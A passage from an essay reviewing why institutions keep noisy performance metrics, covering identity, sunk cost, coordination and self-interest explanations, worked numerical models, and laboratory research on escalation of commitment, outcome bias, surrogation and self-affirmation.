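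**It removes cliffs and thresholds.** A cliff is a point where a tiny change in score causes a large change in reward. North Carolina gave special recognition each year to the 25 schools with the largest gains. Average gains in maths did not differ significantly between small and large schools, but small schools' scores varied more. Kane and Staiger found that the smallest tenth of primary schools were 23 times as likely to win as the largest tenth. The award therefore gave large schools little reason to try. Cliffs also encourage gaming. In Holmström's example, a salesperson who has already reached this month's target delays new sales until next month, whereas a fixed commission makes every sale equally worthwhile.

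James Mirrlees gave a theoretical argument for cliffs. He showed that if noise follows a bell curve, an employer can do almost as well as if it could see effort, by paying a flat wage and punishing only extremely low scores, but very severely. Holmström calls the example "extremely unrealistic", partly because people can adjust their effort as they see their results. Cliffs are also unavoidable when a decision has to be all-or-nothing, such as whether to accept a paper.

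Early versions of the No Child Left Behind Act, a US school law of 2001, would have exposed a school to sanctions if its scores failed to rise in any year. Between 1994 and 1999, the share of North Carolina pupils proficient in maths rose from 55% to 70%, yet fewer than 2% of the state's schools improved in both maths and reading every year. An analysis by Kane, Staiger and Jeffrey Geppert suggested that almost every school in the country would fail the rule at least once in five years, and Congress then rewrote it before passing the law. The final version kept the tests and let states average three years of scores. But it also required each racial and ethnic group within a school to meet the standard, which gave diverse schools more chances to fail through bad luck.

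An institution has a better case for keeping a noisy metric if it publishes the uncertainty, as Arena does with its confidence intervals. This matters less if the institution still gives the full reward to first place.

An institution that believes its metric is the best available should be willing to test it against alternatives, for example by scoring the same people with a second metric for a year before either one affects their pay. Inviting suggestions is weaker evidence of that belief, because it takes little effort and commits nobody to a change.

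## Proposed causes: identity, sunk cost, coordination and self-interest

An organisation that neither reduces a noisy metric's weight nor tests an alternative may still have a good reason, or the law may leave it no choice, as with Medicare's penalties. Otherwise, the four main explanations are identity, sunk cost, coordination and self-interest, which differ on what the people in charge believe. Those who keep a metric because of identity never really accept the evidence, while those who keep it because of coordination or self-interest may accept all of it.

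### Identity: evidence that people don't absorb

Kahneman thinks the executives and advisers at the firm he studied stayed calm because his result was too threatening to take in. Facts that threaten "people's livelihood and self-esteem", he writes, "are simply not absorbed". The process he has in mind runs roughly as follows:

1. A professional gets good scores for several years and comes to see them as proof of skill.
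2. An analysis shows that such scores are mostly luck.
3. Accepting the analysis would mean giving up credit for past successes and confidence in the next decision.
4. The professional doesn't dispute the analysis, but goes on trusting the memory of careful work, which feels far more convincing than a correlation.

The last step would explain why nobody at the firm argued with him. But his phrase combines two causes. The threat to self-esteem belongs to the identity explanation, while the threat to livelihood is a matter of self-interest, since someone who depends on a bonus may understand the analysis perfectly and still say nothing.

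Kahneman's army story also suggests a simpler cause, which is that a vivid impression of one person outweighs a statistic about people in general, whether or not anyone's self-image is at risk. The assessors accepted that their forecasts had failed, yet still felt sure about each new candidate. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity and compared it to a visual illusion, which still looks real to a viewer who knows it is false. The advisers may have had the same experience.

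A study of fund managers fits the identity explanation better. Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) describes work by Choi and Lou on how managers trade after good and bad years. Managers who had beaten the market traded more actively afterwards, as if they had learned that they were skilled, but those who had fallen behind did not become noticeably less active. Protecting a flattering self-image would explain this difference, whereas simply overlooking statistics would give managers no reason to treat good and bad results so differently.

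### How denial spreads through a group

Bénabou built a mathematical model to show how a whole group can end up in denial, even though some of its members should be willing to face bad news. In the model, people work on a shared project and all receive the same news about it. They care about the outcome, but they also enjoy hope and suffer from dread while they wait. Each can accept bad news and stop working on the project, or ignore it and carry on.

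A numerical example shows why one person's choice depends on the others. Suppose a team has built a product around a metric. If the metric is sound, the project is worth 10 to each member when everyone works on it. If the metric is unsound, the project is worth −10. Half of each person's result comes from their own work and half from their colleagues' work. Working costs 1. Before any news arrives, the chance that the metric is sound is 90%. Hope or dread counts half as much as the result itself, so each person's total is

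total = result − cost of working + ½ × expected result

An audit then shows that the metric is unsound.

| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues ignore the news |
|---|---|---|
| Person faces the news | 0 | −7.5 |
| Person ignores the news | −1 | −7 |

In the left column, colleagues have stopped working, so someone who faces the news loses nothing. Someone who ignores it loses 1 from doing the work and 5 from its result, but gains 5 from hope (half of 10). The total is −1, so facing the news is better.

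In the right column, colleagues keep working and cause a loss of 5 whatever the person does. Someone who faces the news also dreads that loss, which subtracts another 2.5, for a total of −7.5. Someone who ignores the news gives up 1 and loses 10 but gains 4 from hope, for a slightly better total of −7. The hope is weaker here because people who habitually ignore bad news can be only 90% sure that the metric is sound, so they expect 8 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10).

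The same team could therefore settle into either honesty or denial. Everyone would be much better off with honesty, but a person surrounded by deniers does better by joining them. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

The effect occurs only if people lose substantially from their colleagues' mistakes. If colleagues' work determined only a tenth of each person's result, facing the news would be better in both columns (0 against −5, and −1.5 against −7). If colleagues' extra work were useful even after bad news, their optimism would make the news less painful and easier to face. This limits what the model can explain about metrics. Denial should not spread this way among Kahneman's advisers, because an adviser loses little when a colleague overestimates their own skill. It could spread more easily in a company that has staked its future on a product whose value depends on one metric.

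The model also implies that denial spreads from managers to employees. A manager's bad decision can put employees out of work, while one employee's wasted effort does the manager little harm. Employees therefore have more reason to copy the manager's attitude to bad news than the manager has to copy theirs. Once everyone has committed to the project, a dissenter who repeats the bad news may only spoil the others' hopes, so they refuse to listen. Bénabou concludes that organisations should protect dissent before they need it, for example through rules for whistle-blowers.

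People in the model care about the future of a project, which is not quite the same as caring about their self-image. Still, Bénabou cites evidence that people with a lot at stake can sincerely believe what suits them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, mid-level managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than either property lawyers or analysts who covered companies outside housing. They were also slower to sell when prices fell. People who privately expected a crash would be unlikely to have risked their own money this way.

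### Sunk cost: defending an earlier choice

A person can also resist the evidence because it threatens a past decision. Barry Staw, who studies behaviour in organisations, described this in the 1970s as escalation of commitment. Applied to a metric, his account has four steps:

1. A manager chooses a metric and spends money and time on it.
2. Evidence arrives that the metric doesn't work.
3. Dropping it would mean admitting, perhaps only privately, that the choice was wrong.
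4. The manager spends more on the metric in the hope that later results will justify the choice.

This explanation depends mainly on the manager feeling responsible for the metric. Someone who inherited it should find it easier to drop, even if the organisation has spent just as much on it. The explanation therefore fits NeurIPS poorly, because the 2021 chairs kept most of the 2014 review process even though they had not designed it.

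The fourth step is also hard to tell apart from a sensible repair. A manager who collects more data may be escalating, but more data also reduces noise. When CMS added Medicare Advantage patients to its readmission measure, the scores became more reliable, whatever the officials' motives were.

In 1989 the accounting researchers Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut showed that a rational manager might also persist with a failing project. In their model, the manager knows the project is failing but the owners do not. If the manager changed course, the owners would learn that the manager's original judgement was poor.

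Suppose half of all managers have good judgement and choose a sound metric 90% of the time. The other half choose a sound one 50% of the time. A board that learns that its manager chose badly should revise the chance that the manager has good judgement from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

Suppose a manager's reputation for good judgement is worth $300,000 in future pay, and admitting that the metric was a mistake would cost the manager about a third of that, or $100,000. Suppose also that a better metric would earn the firm $2 million, of which the manager would receive 1%, or $20,000. The manager is then about $80,000 better off keeping quiet, but the firm loses far more than that.

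This argument holds only while the board doesn't know what the audit found. If it does, it already puts the chance at 17%, and the manager might as well change the metric and collect the $20,000. The argument therefore applies best to a private finding like Kahneman's, and much less well to readmission penalties or conference review, where the evidence is public. An organisation may still want to hide a mistake from outsiders, such as clients who have not seen the audit.

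*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who makes investments and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates what they have learned, because a bold move looks like a sign of good information. Later the manager becomes too reluctant to act on new evidence, because changing direction would suggest that the earlier information was bad. If managers treat metrics like the investments in this model, a new manager will often replace the old metric, and may do so on weak evidence. The replacement then becomes hard to remove.

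### Coordination: waiting for other users

A metric is often more useful when other people use it too. A university can compare job candidates more easily if they have published at the same few conferences, and a company can compare AI models more easily if their developers report the same benchmark. A small game shows how this can keep a bad metric in use. Each user's gain is

gain = share of other users on the same metric + quality of the metric

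The old metric has a quality of 0.2 and the new one has a quality of 0.5.

| Situation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the old metric | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |
| One user switches alone | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Everyone uses the new metric | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

Everyone would gain from a joint move, but a user who moves alone loses more than half of their gain. If a share *x* of users have already moved, joining them pays when

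*x* + 0.5 > (1 − *x*) + 0.2

which means that *x* must exceed 0.35. Once more than 35% of users have moved, the rest have a reason to follow. With fewer, even the users who have moved would do better to go back.

The threshold equals half of (1 − the new metric's quality advantage), so a user would switch alone if the improvement were large enough. The same formula applies when the new metric is worse. If its quality were only 0.1, users would still abandon the old metric after 55% had moved.

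In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) studied how customers switch from one technical standard to another. Customers rarely all switch at once, so the earliest adopters bear an unfair share of the disadvantages of being incompatible with everyone else. Customers may therefore keep the old standard even when switching would benefit them as a group, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia".

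The metric game can show the same effect. Suppose 10% of the users move each year for four years. By then 40% have moved, so the rest follow in the fifth year.

| Year | Share on the new metric | Gain for the first group to move | Gain for those still on the old metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.5 | – |

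Over four years, the first group loses 1.8 compared with the original 1.2 a year, and those who wait lose 1.0. At an extra 0.3 a year, the first group needs six more years to make up its loss, and the others need a little over three. Every user wants the change but would prefer that someone else start it.

Users who wait also lose, because fewer and fewer others share their metric. Farrell and Saloner show that this can produce the opposite problem, "excess momentum", in which a new standard spreads too easily because its adopters ignore the harm to those they leave behind.

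One large user can break the deadlock. If a government agency controls 40% of the hiring in a field and switches all of it to another metric, everyone else gains by following. The agency would earn 0.9 in the first year instead of 1.2, counting the benefit of comparability within its own hiring. If the others followed a year later, it would earn 1.5 a year from then on and recover its first-year loss in the second year.

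False beliefs about other people can produce the same deadlock. Suppose every user privately prefers the new metric but thinks that only 10% of the others would move. Moving then seems to offer 0.6 and staying 1.1, so nobody moves, and each user takes the others' inaction as a sign that they are satisfied. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. An anonymous survey could correct the belief about what others think, but users would also need a reason to expect the others to act, such as a pledge that takes effect only when 40% of users have signed it.

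Academic hiring shows how two groups can each keep relying on a metric because the other does. Employers count papers at leading conferences partly because strong researchers send their best work there, and researchers do so partly because employers count those papers. Even if both groups knew that another committee would have rejected half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS, neither would gain much by changing its behavior alone.

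Coordination explains much less when people can use two metrics at once. In the game, a user who added the new metric to the old one would keep full comparability and get the new metric's better quality, for a gain of 1.5 before costs. This beats using the old metric alone unless running the second one costs more than 0.3. AI developers routinely report many benchmark scores for the same model, so the need for comparison explains why they keep an old benchmark but not why they would refuse to add a better one. Researchers are more tied to an established conference because they usually can't submit the same paper to two at once.

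The coordination explanation hardly applies to a private bonus formula. The firm Kahneman described could have changed how it paid its advisers without waiting for other firms, although it might have worried about losing advisers to rivals that still paid for last year's returns.

### Self-interest: winners and people who need an excuse

People who score well on a metric have a reason to defend it, because their scores bring them money and promotion. Promotion can also give them influence over which metrics the organisation uses. If auditors criticise the metric after it has been in use for some years, many of the people in charge may owe their positions to it.

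But if the metric is mostly noise, high scorers have little to gain from keeping it, because most of them will regress close to the average next year. Those who believed the audit would expect almost the same chance of a bonus next year as anyone else, and might prefer a steady salary. High scorers therefore have a strong reason to defend the metric only if they doubt the audit, which brings back the identity explanation, or if they fear that people will question promotions they already have.

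Systematic error and gaming give some participants a lasting advantage. A hospital with healthier patients can expect a good score every year, and an AI developer that can afford many private tests has a better chance of publishing a lucky result. Self-interest therefore explains resistance to correcting a biased or easily gamed metric better than it explains attachment to a metric that is pure noise.

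A noisy metric can be more valuable to the people who make decisions with it than to the people it scores. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Structure and Performance of the Money Management Industry*, describe the treasurer's office of a company with a pension plan. The staff there choose investment firms, but they also have to justify the results to their superiors. This shapes how they work:

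1. They give the money to outside firms, which can take the blame for poor returns.
2. They hire consultants to help choose those firms, which spreads the responsibility further.
3. They pick firms with excellent records, because few people will criticise that choice afterwards.
4. If returns disappoint, they may fire the firm as a scapegoat, hire another recent winner and promise better results.

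In the paper's words, outside managers give the office "an extra layer of people to blame".

Suppose an official can hire either a famous firm or an unknown one that should earn slightly more. Each has a 40% chance of disappointing. After a disappointment, the official has a 5% chance of losing their job if they hired the famous firm and a 25% chance if they hired the unknown one. The overall risk to their job is therefore 2% with the famous firm and 10% with the unknown one. An official who receives none of the extra return will choose the famous firm to protect their job, even if they know its record is mostly luck.

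The data in the paper fit this account without proving it. Between 1983 and 1989, the average pension fund's shares earned 1.3 percentage points a year less, before fees, than the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Yet investment firms that had beaten their peers kept attracting clients. A firm gained about 1.3% more accounts in the following year for each percentage point a year by which it had beaten the average over three years. Lakonishok and colleagues admit that choosing firms this way may have been partly rational, since they found some consistency in which managers did better. They also suggest that staff may have been overconfident about their ability to pick winners, which would be closer to the identity explanation.

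Sponsors responded somewhat to the poor results. The 200 largest plans raised the share of their assets in index funds from 2.5% in 1980 to 15.5% in 1987, but the share had fallen slightly to 14.4% by 1990. Index funds give the staff fewer bad results to explain, but also less to do. Lakonishok and colleagues suggest that the threat to these jobs may be why index funds did not spread further.

ThinkAdvisor's *The real reason pensions rely on consultants and past performance* (2015) reports a more recent study, from the University of Oxford and the University of Connecticut, that reached a similar conclusion. Pension funds rely on past returns and consultants' recommendations, although neither predicts much. The researchers argue that the funds use both because they are easy to defend if something goes wrong, and don't treat them as real forecasts.

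A famous firm's record would protect nobody from blame if every trustee and journalist knew that past returns were a poor guide. The blame explanation therefore depends on either an audience that still believes in the metric or a custom that makes the usual choice safe. Lakonishok and colleagues describe such a custom, in which sponsors expect their superiors to compare them with other sponsors. This makes an unusual strategy risky for a sponsor even when it is sensible. Blame thus works much like coordination, because each sponsor's safest choice depends on what the others do.

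### Metrics kept for appearances

Institutions may also keep a metric to satisfy the public, regulators or donors. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect a properly run organisation to have them. A hospital or school that measures performance looks well managed. If following the rules closely would disrupt the real work, the organisation files the reports, carries on much as before, and avoids checking too carefully whether the reports mean anything. Evidence that the metric is noisy then changes little, because the metric still makes the organisation look well managed as long as outsiders can see it.

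*The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) reports some evidence of public bodies that only appear to have monitoring in place. It also describes a study of US states that paid for results in education. Officials said they managed schools by output, but school boards and directors said otherwise and continued as before.

However, Meyer and Rowan's argument works best for metrics that have little effect inside the organisation. Medicare does pay penalised hospitals less, and fund managers do receive bigger bonuses after good years. A wish to look well managed could explain why an organisation keeps publishing a number, but it doesn't explain on its own why the organisation still bases pay on it.

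### How a good metric becomes a noisy one

Some organisations chose a sound metric that later stopped working. Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta called the result the performance paradox in a 1994 paper. As van Thiel and Leeuw explain it, the paradox is a weak correlation between performance and the indicators that should measure it, which arises because indicators tend to wear out. Meyer and Gupta gave four reasons:

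- **Positive learning.** Everyone improves until the indicator can no longer pick out bad performers.
- **Perverse learning.** People find out what the indicator covers and raise their scores without improving the work as a whole.
- **Selection.** The organisation replaces its weaker performers, so those who remain differ less.
- **Suppression.** People ignore differences in performance.

Positive learning and selection lower reliability even if the noise stays the same. Suppose signal and noise variance are both 1 when an organisation adopts a metric, so its reliability is 0.5. If training and hiring cut the signal variance to 0.25, reliability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.2. The metric is now much worse at ranking people because it helped to improve them, or because the organisation used it to choose them. Its supporters can point to real past success, which makes it harder to persuade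 the organisation to drop it.

Perverse learning means gaming the metric. For example, Britain's National Health Service agreed that no patient should spend more than two years on the waiting list for an operation, and average recorded waits fell. But the recorded wait began only at a patient's first hospital consultation, and hospitals had postponed those consultations, so patients waited as long as before.

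An indicator can also make good work look bad. The percentage of crimes solved by the Dutch police fell while the number of offenders arrested, prosecuted and punished rose. This was partly because the police caught more groups who had committed a single crime together, so there were fewer solved crimes per offender. The police would have a self-interested reason to attack this indicator, so both critics and supporters of an audit may have something to gain.

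*The running down of performance measures* (Meyer, 2010) argues that people's responses to a measure make it less useful for telling good performance from bad. This explains how a metric loses its value, but not why institutions keep it afterwards. It also suggests that a replacement can start out better and then decline in the same way, so a poor result ten years later would not prove that the replacement was a mistake.

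### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these causes can produce the same behaviour. For example, identity and self-interest would both lead high scorers to resist change. A firm could tell the two apart by guaranteeing high scorers' pay for a few years while it changes the metric. Those who were protecting their income would probably stop objecting, while those who were protecting their view of themselves would probably continue.

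When people privately doubt a metric, identity is probably not their main reason for keeping it, but their doubt fits several other explanations. A manager hiding a mistake, an official who needs an excuse and a user waiting for others to switch may all know that the metric is bad. The official and the waiting user may also both switch when a large user does. However, the waiting user gains more from a better metric, while the official only needs one that respected organisations have adopted, even if it is just as noisy.

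The table shows what each explanation predicts when it is the main cause.

| | Identity | Sunk cost | Coordination | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who resists most | People who see their scores as proof of skill | People who chose the metric or defended it publicly | Users who would have to move first | People with a lasting advantage, or whom the metric protects from blame |
| Private doubt alongside public use | Rare | Rare if managers are justifying the choice to themselves, common if they are hiding a mistake | Common | Common, especially among people who need an excuse |
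| Effect of a new leader | Small if the leader rose through the same scores, larger if an outsider faces the evidence and staff follow | Large, because the new leader did not choose the metric | Small, unless the leader can persuade other organisations | Small if the new leader has the same interests |
| Effect when one large user moves | Small | Small, though it may provide a respectable reason to change | Large once enough users have moved | Small for high scorers, large for people who need an excuse |
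| Quality of the successor | Often no better, if it has to flatter the same people | Uncertain, because new leaders may change too eagerly | Usually better, though users can rush to a worse one | Often no better, if it has to serve the same interests |

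## Laboratory experiments on the proposed causes

Laboratory researchers can vary one possible cause of persistence at a time, such as who made an earlier decision or what people know about each other's opinions. Most participants are students, and few tasks involve a real incentive metric. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a cause can affect decisions than of how often it keeps a metric in use.

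### Responsibility for an earlier choice

The sunk-cost explanation owes much to an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976. Business students played an executive at a company with two struggling divisions, one for consumer products and one for industrial products. The experiment had three stages:

1. One division received $10 million for research. Some students chose the division themselves, while others read that someone else had chosen it.
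2. The students saw the next five years of results. Either the chosen division had recovered while the other declined further, or the reverse had happened.
3. The students divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that the 119 students who had made the first choice gave their division 64.8% of the new money after bad results and 46.0% after good ones, or about $13 million compared with $9.2 million. The difference was smaller among students who had not made the first choice. Staw concluded that people invest more in a failing project to justify having chosen it.

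Armstrong and colleagues object that the students had too little information to know which division deserved the money. A division in trouble might need research more than a healthy one does. The experiment can therefore show that responsibility changes a decision, but not that it makes the decision worse.

They also repeated the experiment with advertising and product design instead of research. All 365 students made the first choice themselves. Averaged over seven versions, the students gave their division 54.1% of the money after bad results and 55.2% after good ones, so bad results did not attract more money.

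Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), tested the effect of responsibility using Staw's original case and 365 Polish speakers. Participants gave more to a division that had done well. Having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect on how much they gave (*p* = 0.83), and the effect was not detectably larger after bad results (*p* = 0.70). With about 90 people in each of the four conditions, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two conditions, so it could have missed a smaller effect. It also left out Staw's step of having students explain their first choice in writing, which may have strengthened their commitment.

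German students showed the effect more often. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt ran four versions of the experiment in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (2012). The table compares students who had chosen the failing division with students who had inherited it. The last column divides the difference between the two groups by the typical spread of individual answers.

| Experiment | Students compared | Share given by those who chose the division | Share given by those who inherited it | Difference in standard deviations |
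|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 47% | 45% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 204 | 50% | 43% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 164 | 57% | 43% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 204 | 50% | 39% | 0.5 |

In the first experiment, students asked for expert information but never received it, which may have affected how they divided the money.

These differences could arise even if nobody was defending a mistake. Students who chose a division presumably thought it had better prospects, while perhaps half of those who inherited a choice would have agreed with it. Suppose everyone gives 60% of the money to the division they prefer and 40% to the other. Students who chose a division would then give it 60%, and students who inherited the choice would give it 50% on average, a gap of 10 percentage points that is about as large as those in the table. Someone who designed a metric may likewise defend it because they still believe the reasons for it, rather than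 from fear of admitting an error.

Other retests are mixed. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed replication of Staw's experiment (the Polish one) and one with mixed results. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. Martens and Orzen's *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021) used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment.

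Wider research on sunk costs also suggests that people's answers about imaginary companies may be a poor guide to what they would do at work. Białek and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Marcello Negrini, Arno Riedl and Matthias Wibral in which the same people were swayed by sunk costs in hypothetical stories but did the opposite in a task that measured their behaviour.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies, cover many more experiments. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) compared the many factors that researchers had linked to escalation. A meta-analysis can overstate an effect if failed experiments remain unpublished, and this one predates most of the replications described here. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) combined 98 estimates of the sunk-cost effect and found clear evidence that it exists, but its size depended on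 the type of decision. For decisions about whether to use something already paid for, the effect weakened with time. If metrics follow the same pattern, sunk cost should matter most soon after an organisation adopts a metric, and it would not explain well why a metric has lasted decades.

There is less evidence from working organisations. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested whether a company can reduce escalation by having a different person make the later decision, and found conditional support. But according to Armstrong and colleagues, the study found no sign of the bias they tested for in their own work, in which bad results attract more money. The participants all came from one organisation and were deciding about selling expenses, and the researchers suspected that they were too familiar with such decisions to show the bias. People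 deciding about an established bonus formula are probably familiar with those decisions too.

### How responsible people judge expert evidence

An audit matters only if the people in charge read it and judge it fairly. Schultze and colleagues tested whether people do both by offering their students expert reports before the final decision. Half of the reports recommended more investment in the failing division and half advised against it.

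In the third experiment, students could read four of eight reports. Both those who had chosen the division and those who had inherited it asked for favourable and unfavourable reports about equally often. But those who had chosen it rated the favourable reports higher for credibility, relevance and expertise, and the unfavourable ones lower, than those who had inherited it. The groups differed by about 0.4 points on an 11-point scale. This difference statistically accounted for about a third of the link between responsibility and investment.

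The fourth experiment gave every student four reports and varied their quality. A weak report might predict a recovery based on events in distant, irrelevant markets, while a strong one gave sound economic reasons. The students who had chosen the division again rated the reports as more favourable to investment, but they also responded to quality. Strong unfavourable reports lowered investment by €1.92 million, from €9.65 million to €7.73 million, while responsibility for the first choice raised it by €2.31 million.

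A manager who commissions an audit of their own metric may therefore be sincere and still judge the results too leniently. A careful audit should help, because it is harder to dismiss than a careless one. The bias was also small, and in the fourth experiment it came partly from students who had inherited the division and were unusually critical of it, so a newcomer does not necessarily judge an old metric neutrally.

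### Punishing people for bad luck

People can also keep rewarding noise when they didn't choose the metric and have nothing to defend. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave the name outcome bias to the habit of judging a decision by its outcome, even when the outcome is no evidence of the decision's quality. Participants rated the same hypothetical choice, such as a doctor's decision about treatment, more favourably if it had ended well. The outcome also affected how competent they expected the doctor to be in future.

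The original experiment on outcome bias had only 20 participants, each of whom judged both the successful and the unsuccessful version of a decision. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, reports a preregistered replication with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, and the bias still appeared. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists this as a successful replication.

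Hypothetical judgements cost nothing, so Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, put money at stake. In the first wave, 266 students at two American universities took part in a game with 13 rounds:

1. One player, the agent, could pay to improve another player's chance of winning a prize.
2. A random draw then decided whether the other player, the principal, won.
3. The principal saw exactly how much the agent had paid and could spend money to punish the agent.
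4. The computer matched the players with new partners for the next round, so nobody could build a reputation.

Principals punished an unlucky draw as much as they punished a drop of 1.4 standard deviations in the agent's payment. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, they should have ignored the draw, because the payment already showed how hard the agent had tried.

Knowing the result also made principals worse at using information about effort. Their punishments responded twice as strongly to effort when they had to choose them before the draw. Showing people a useless number can therefore make their decisions worse, which would not happen with the fully rational employer in Holmström's model. A firm with good information about how someone worked might make better decisions if managers assessed that work before seeing the person's annual score.

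Few principals protected themselves from the bias. Of those who could choose whether to see the result before or after punishing, nearly 90% looked first when looking was free, and 30% were willing to pay to look. This choice resembles a firm's decision about whether to keep using a number after learning that it is noise, but a principal might look out of curiosity while intending to ignore the result.

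Disappointment at losing the prize probably does not explain why principals punished bad luck, because online participants with no stake in the prize punished it just as heavily, at their own expense. Other participants saw one round and guessed the agent's average effort across all rounds. Bad luck lowered their guesses as much as a fall in observed effort of 0.25 standard deviations did. They treated a random draw as a clue to the agent's character, the same mistake a firm makes when it promotes someone for a lucky year.

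Brownback and Kuhn link this to an explanation by Mehmet Gurdal and colleagues. In ordinary life, people usually have some influence over results, so judging by results works well enough, and they carry the habit into situations where it doesn't. Gurdal's team found that outcomes mattered less as punishment cost more, so the habit may weaken when it becomes expensive. A 2014 study found that professional basketball coaches also gave too much weight to whether their team had won, relative to other information about how it had played.

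Outcome bias is one simple explanation for the bonuses paid to the advisers Kahneman studied. The executives could have accepted that one year's returns were mostly luck and still felt that last year's top performer deserved a larger bonus. This explanation doesn't assume that the executives felt their self-image was threatened, had already invested in the formula or were concerned about other firms.

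The same experiment includes a small test of self-interest. When agents could force the principal to see the result before setting their punishment, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad, and 64% were willing to pay to do so. By choosing what the principal saw, they reduced their punishments. People who have just scored well on a noisy metric can gain in a similar way by drawing attention to it, even if their luck won't last.

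### When the measure replaces the goal

Managers may also stop noticing the difference between a metric and what it is meant to measure, which accounting researchers call surrogation. For example, a manager who wants satisfied customers may come to treat a customer survey score as satisfaction itself. Evidence that the survey is noisy would then seem irrelevant, because the manager now aims to raise the score.

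In 2012, Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler tested whether incentive pay leads people to treat a measure of a strategy as the strategy itself. Participants acted as managers and earned money according to measures of a company's strategy. Those whose pay depended on a single measure were more likely to treat it as the strategy. Paying them on several measures of the same goal reduced the problem, presumably because people who see measures differ remember that none of them is the goal. In a 2013 paper, the same researchers found that participants made this mistake less when they had helped to select the strategy.

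The second result seems to conflict with Staw's finding that students became more attached to a choice they had taken part in. Both results make sense if people become attached to whatever they chose. A manager who helped choose customer satisfaction as the goal has a reason to ask whether the survey measures it, while one who chose the survey has a reason to defend it. Organisations might therefore benefit from involving managers in setting goals and having others review the metrics, though neither experiment tested this combination.

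Surrogation should also have a different remedy from the other causes. People who have confused the metric with the goal need only a reminder of the goal, which a second measure can easily provide, whereas people hiding a mistake need a safe way to admit it. The experiments lasted only hours, so they cannot show whether the reminder keeps working once people get used to it.

### Evidence that threatens people's view of their ability

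Experiments on identity often give participants feedback on their own intelligence. In 2011 the economists David Eil and Justin Rao reported that people who learned how they ranked on an intelligence test gave roughly the right weight to good news but too little to bad news. If this were a general rule, professionals would tend to underrate any audit that made their success look like luck.

The difference has proved hard to reproduce. In a 2019 paper, Alexander Coutts compared how people responded to news about their ability, news about money and news about neutral facts. Participants revised their beliefs in much the same way in all three cases, so wishful thinking about themselves could not explain their errors.

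People's memory of bad feedback may matter more than their first reaction to it. Florian Zimmermann (2020) gave participants feedback on an intelligence test and asked for their beliefs either soon afterwards or a month later. Good and bad feedback both changed beliefs at first. After a month, the effect of good feedback remained but the effect of bad feedback had faded, partly because participants recalled it less well. Paying participants for accurate beliefs reduced the bias.

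That pattern fits the calm at Kahneman's dinner better than immediate denial does. The executives could have believed the analysis that evening and remembered it only vaguely when they next set bonuses. If so, an organisation should show managers the audit results each time they use the metric, since a single presentation may have little lasting effect.

Researchers can also test the identity explanation by reducing the threat to people's self-image. In a self-affirmation exercise, people write about a value that matters to them, such as friendship or religion, before they receive unwelcome information. The theory predicts that feeling secure in one part of life helps people accept criticism in another. Niro Sivanathan and colleagues reported in 2008 that affirming an unrelated value made people less committed to a failing investment. Affirming their skill at making decisions could have the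 opposite effect, perhaps because it suggested that the original choice had been sound. Praising managers' judgement before telling them that their metric rewards noise could therefore backfire.

The benefits of self-affirmation are small and uncertain. A 2015 meta-analysis of health research by Tracy Epton and colleagues found that it made people more willing to accept threatening messages, but by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. In 2017, Paul Hanselman and colleagues repeated the exercise in schools in a place where it had previously narrowed racial gaps in grades. They found no effect and could rule out a benefit larger than 0.1 standard deviations. School grades are a different outcome from accepting an audit, but the failure makes it harder to rely on the exercise in any setting.

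Schultze and colleagues' second experiment also raises doubts about the role of self-image. Students who had chosen the division believed that a conference presentation would show their photograph beside their decisions, which should have made the failure more embarrassing. They still looked for unfavourable reports as readily as other students did, and the effect of responsibility on investment was smaller than in the two later experiments, where students did not expect this exposure. The comparison between experiments is rough because they differed in other ways.

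### Norms that most people would rather drop

David Smerdon, Theo Offerman and Uri Gneezy (2020) studied why bad norms survive, using a coordination game in which people earn more by behaving as others do. They compared two explanations. The first is that everyone knows the others also dislike the norm, but nobody can gain by being the only one to abandon it. The second is pluralistic ignorance, in which people keep to the norm because they don't know what the others want. The results clearly supported the second explanation. Norms were also more persistent when payoffs depended more strongly on what others did. If metrics persist for the same reason, an anonymous survey of researchers' views on a benchmark might do more to end its use than a new benchmark would.

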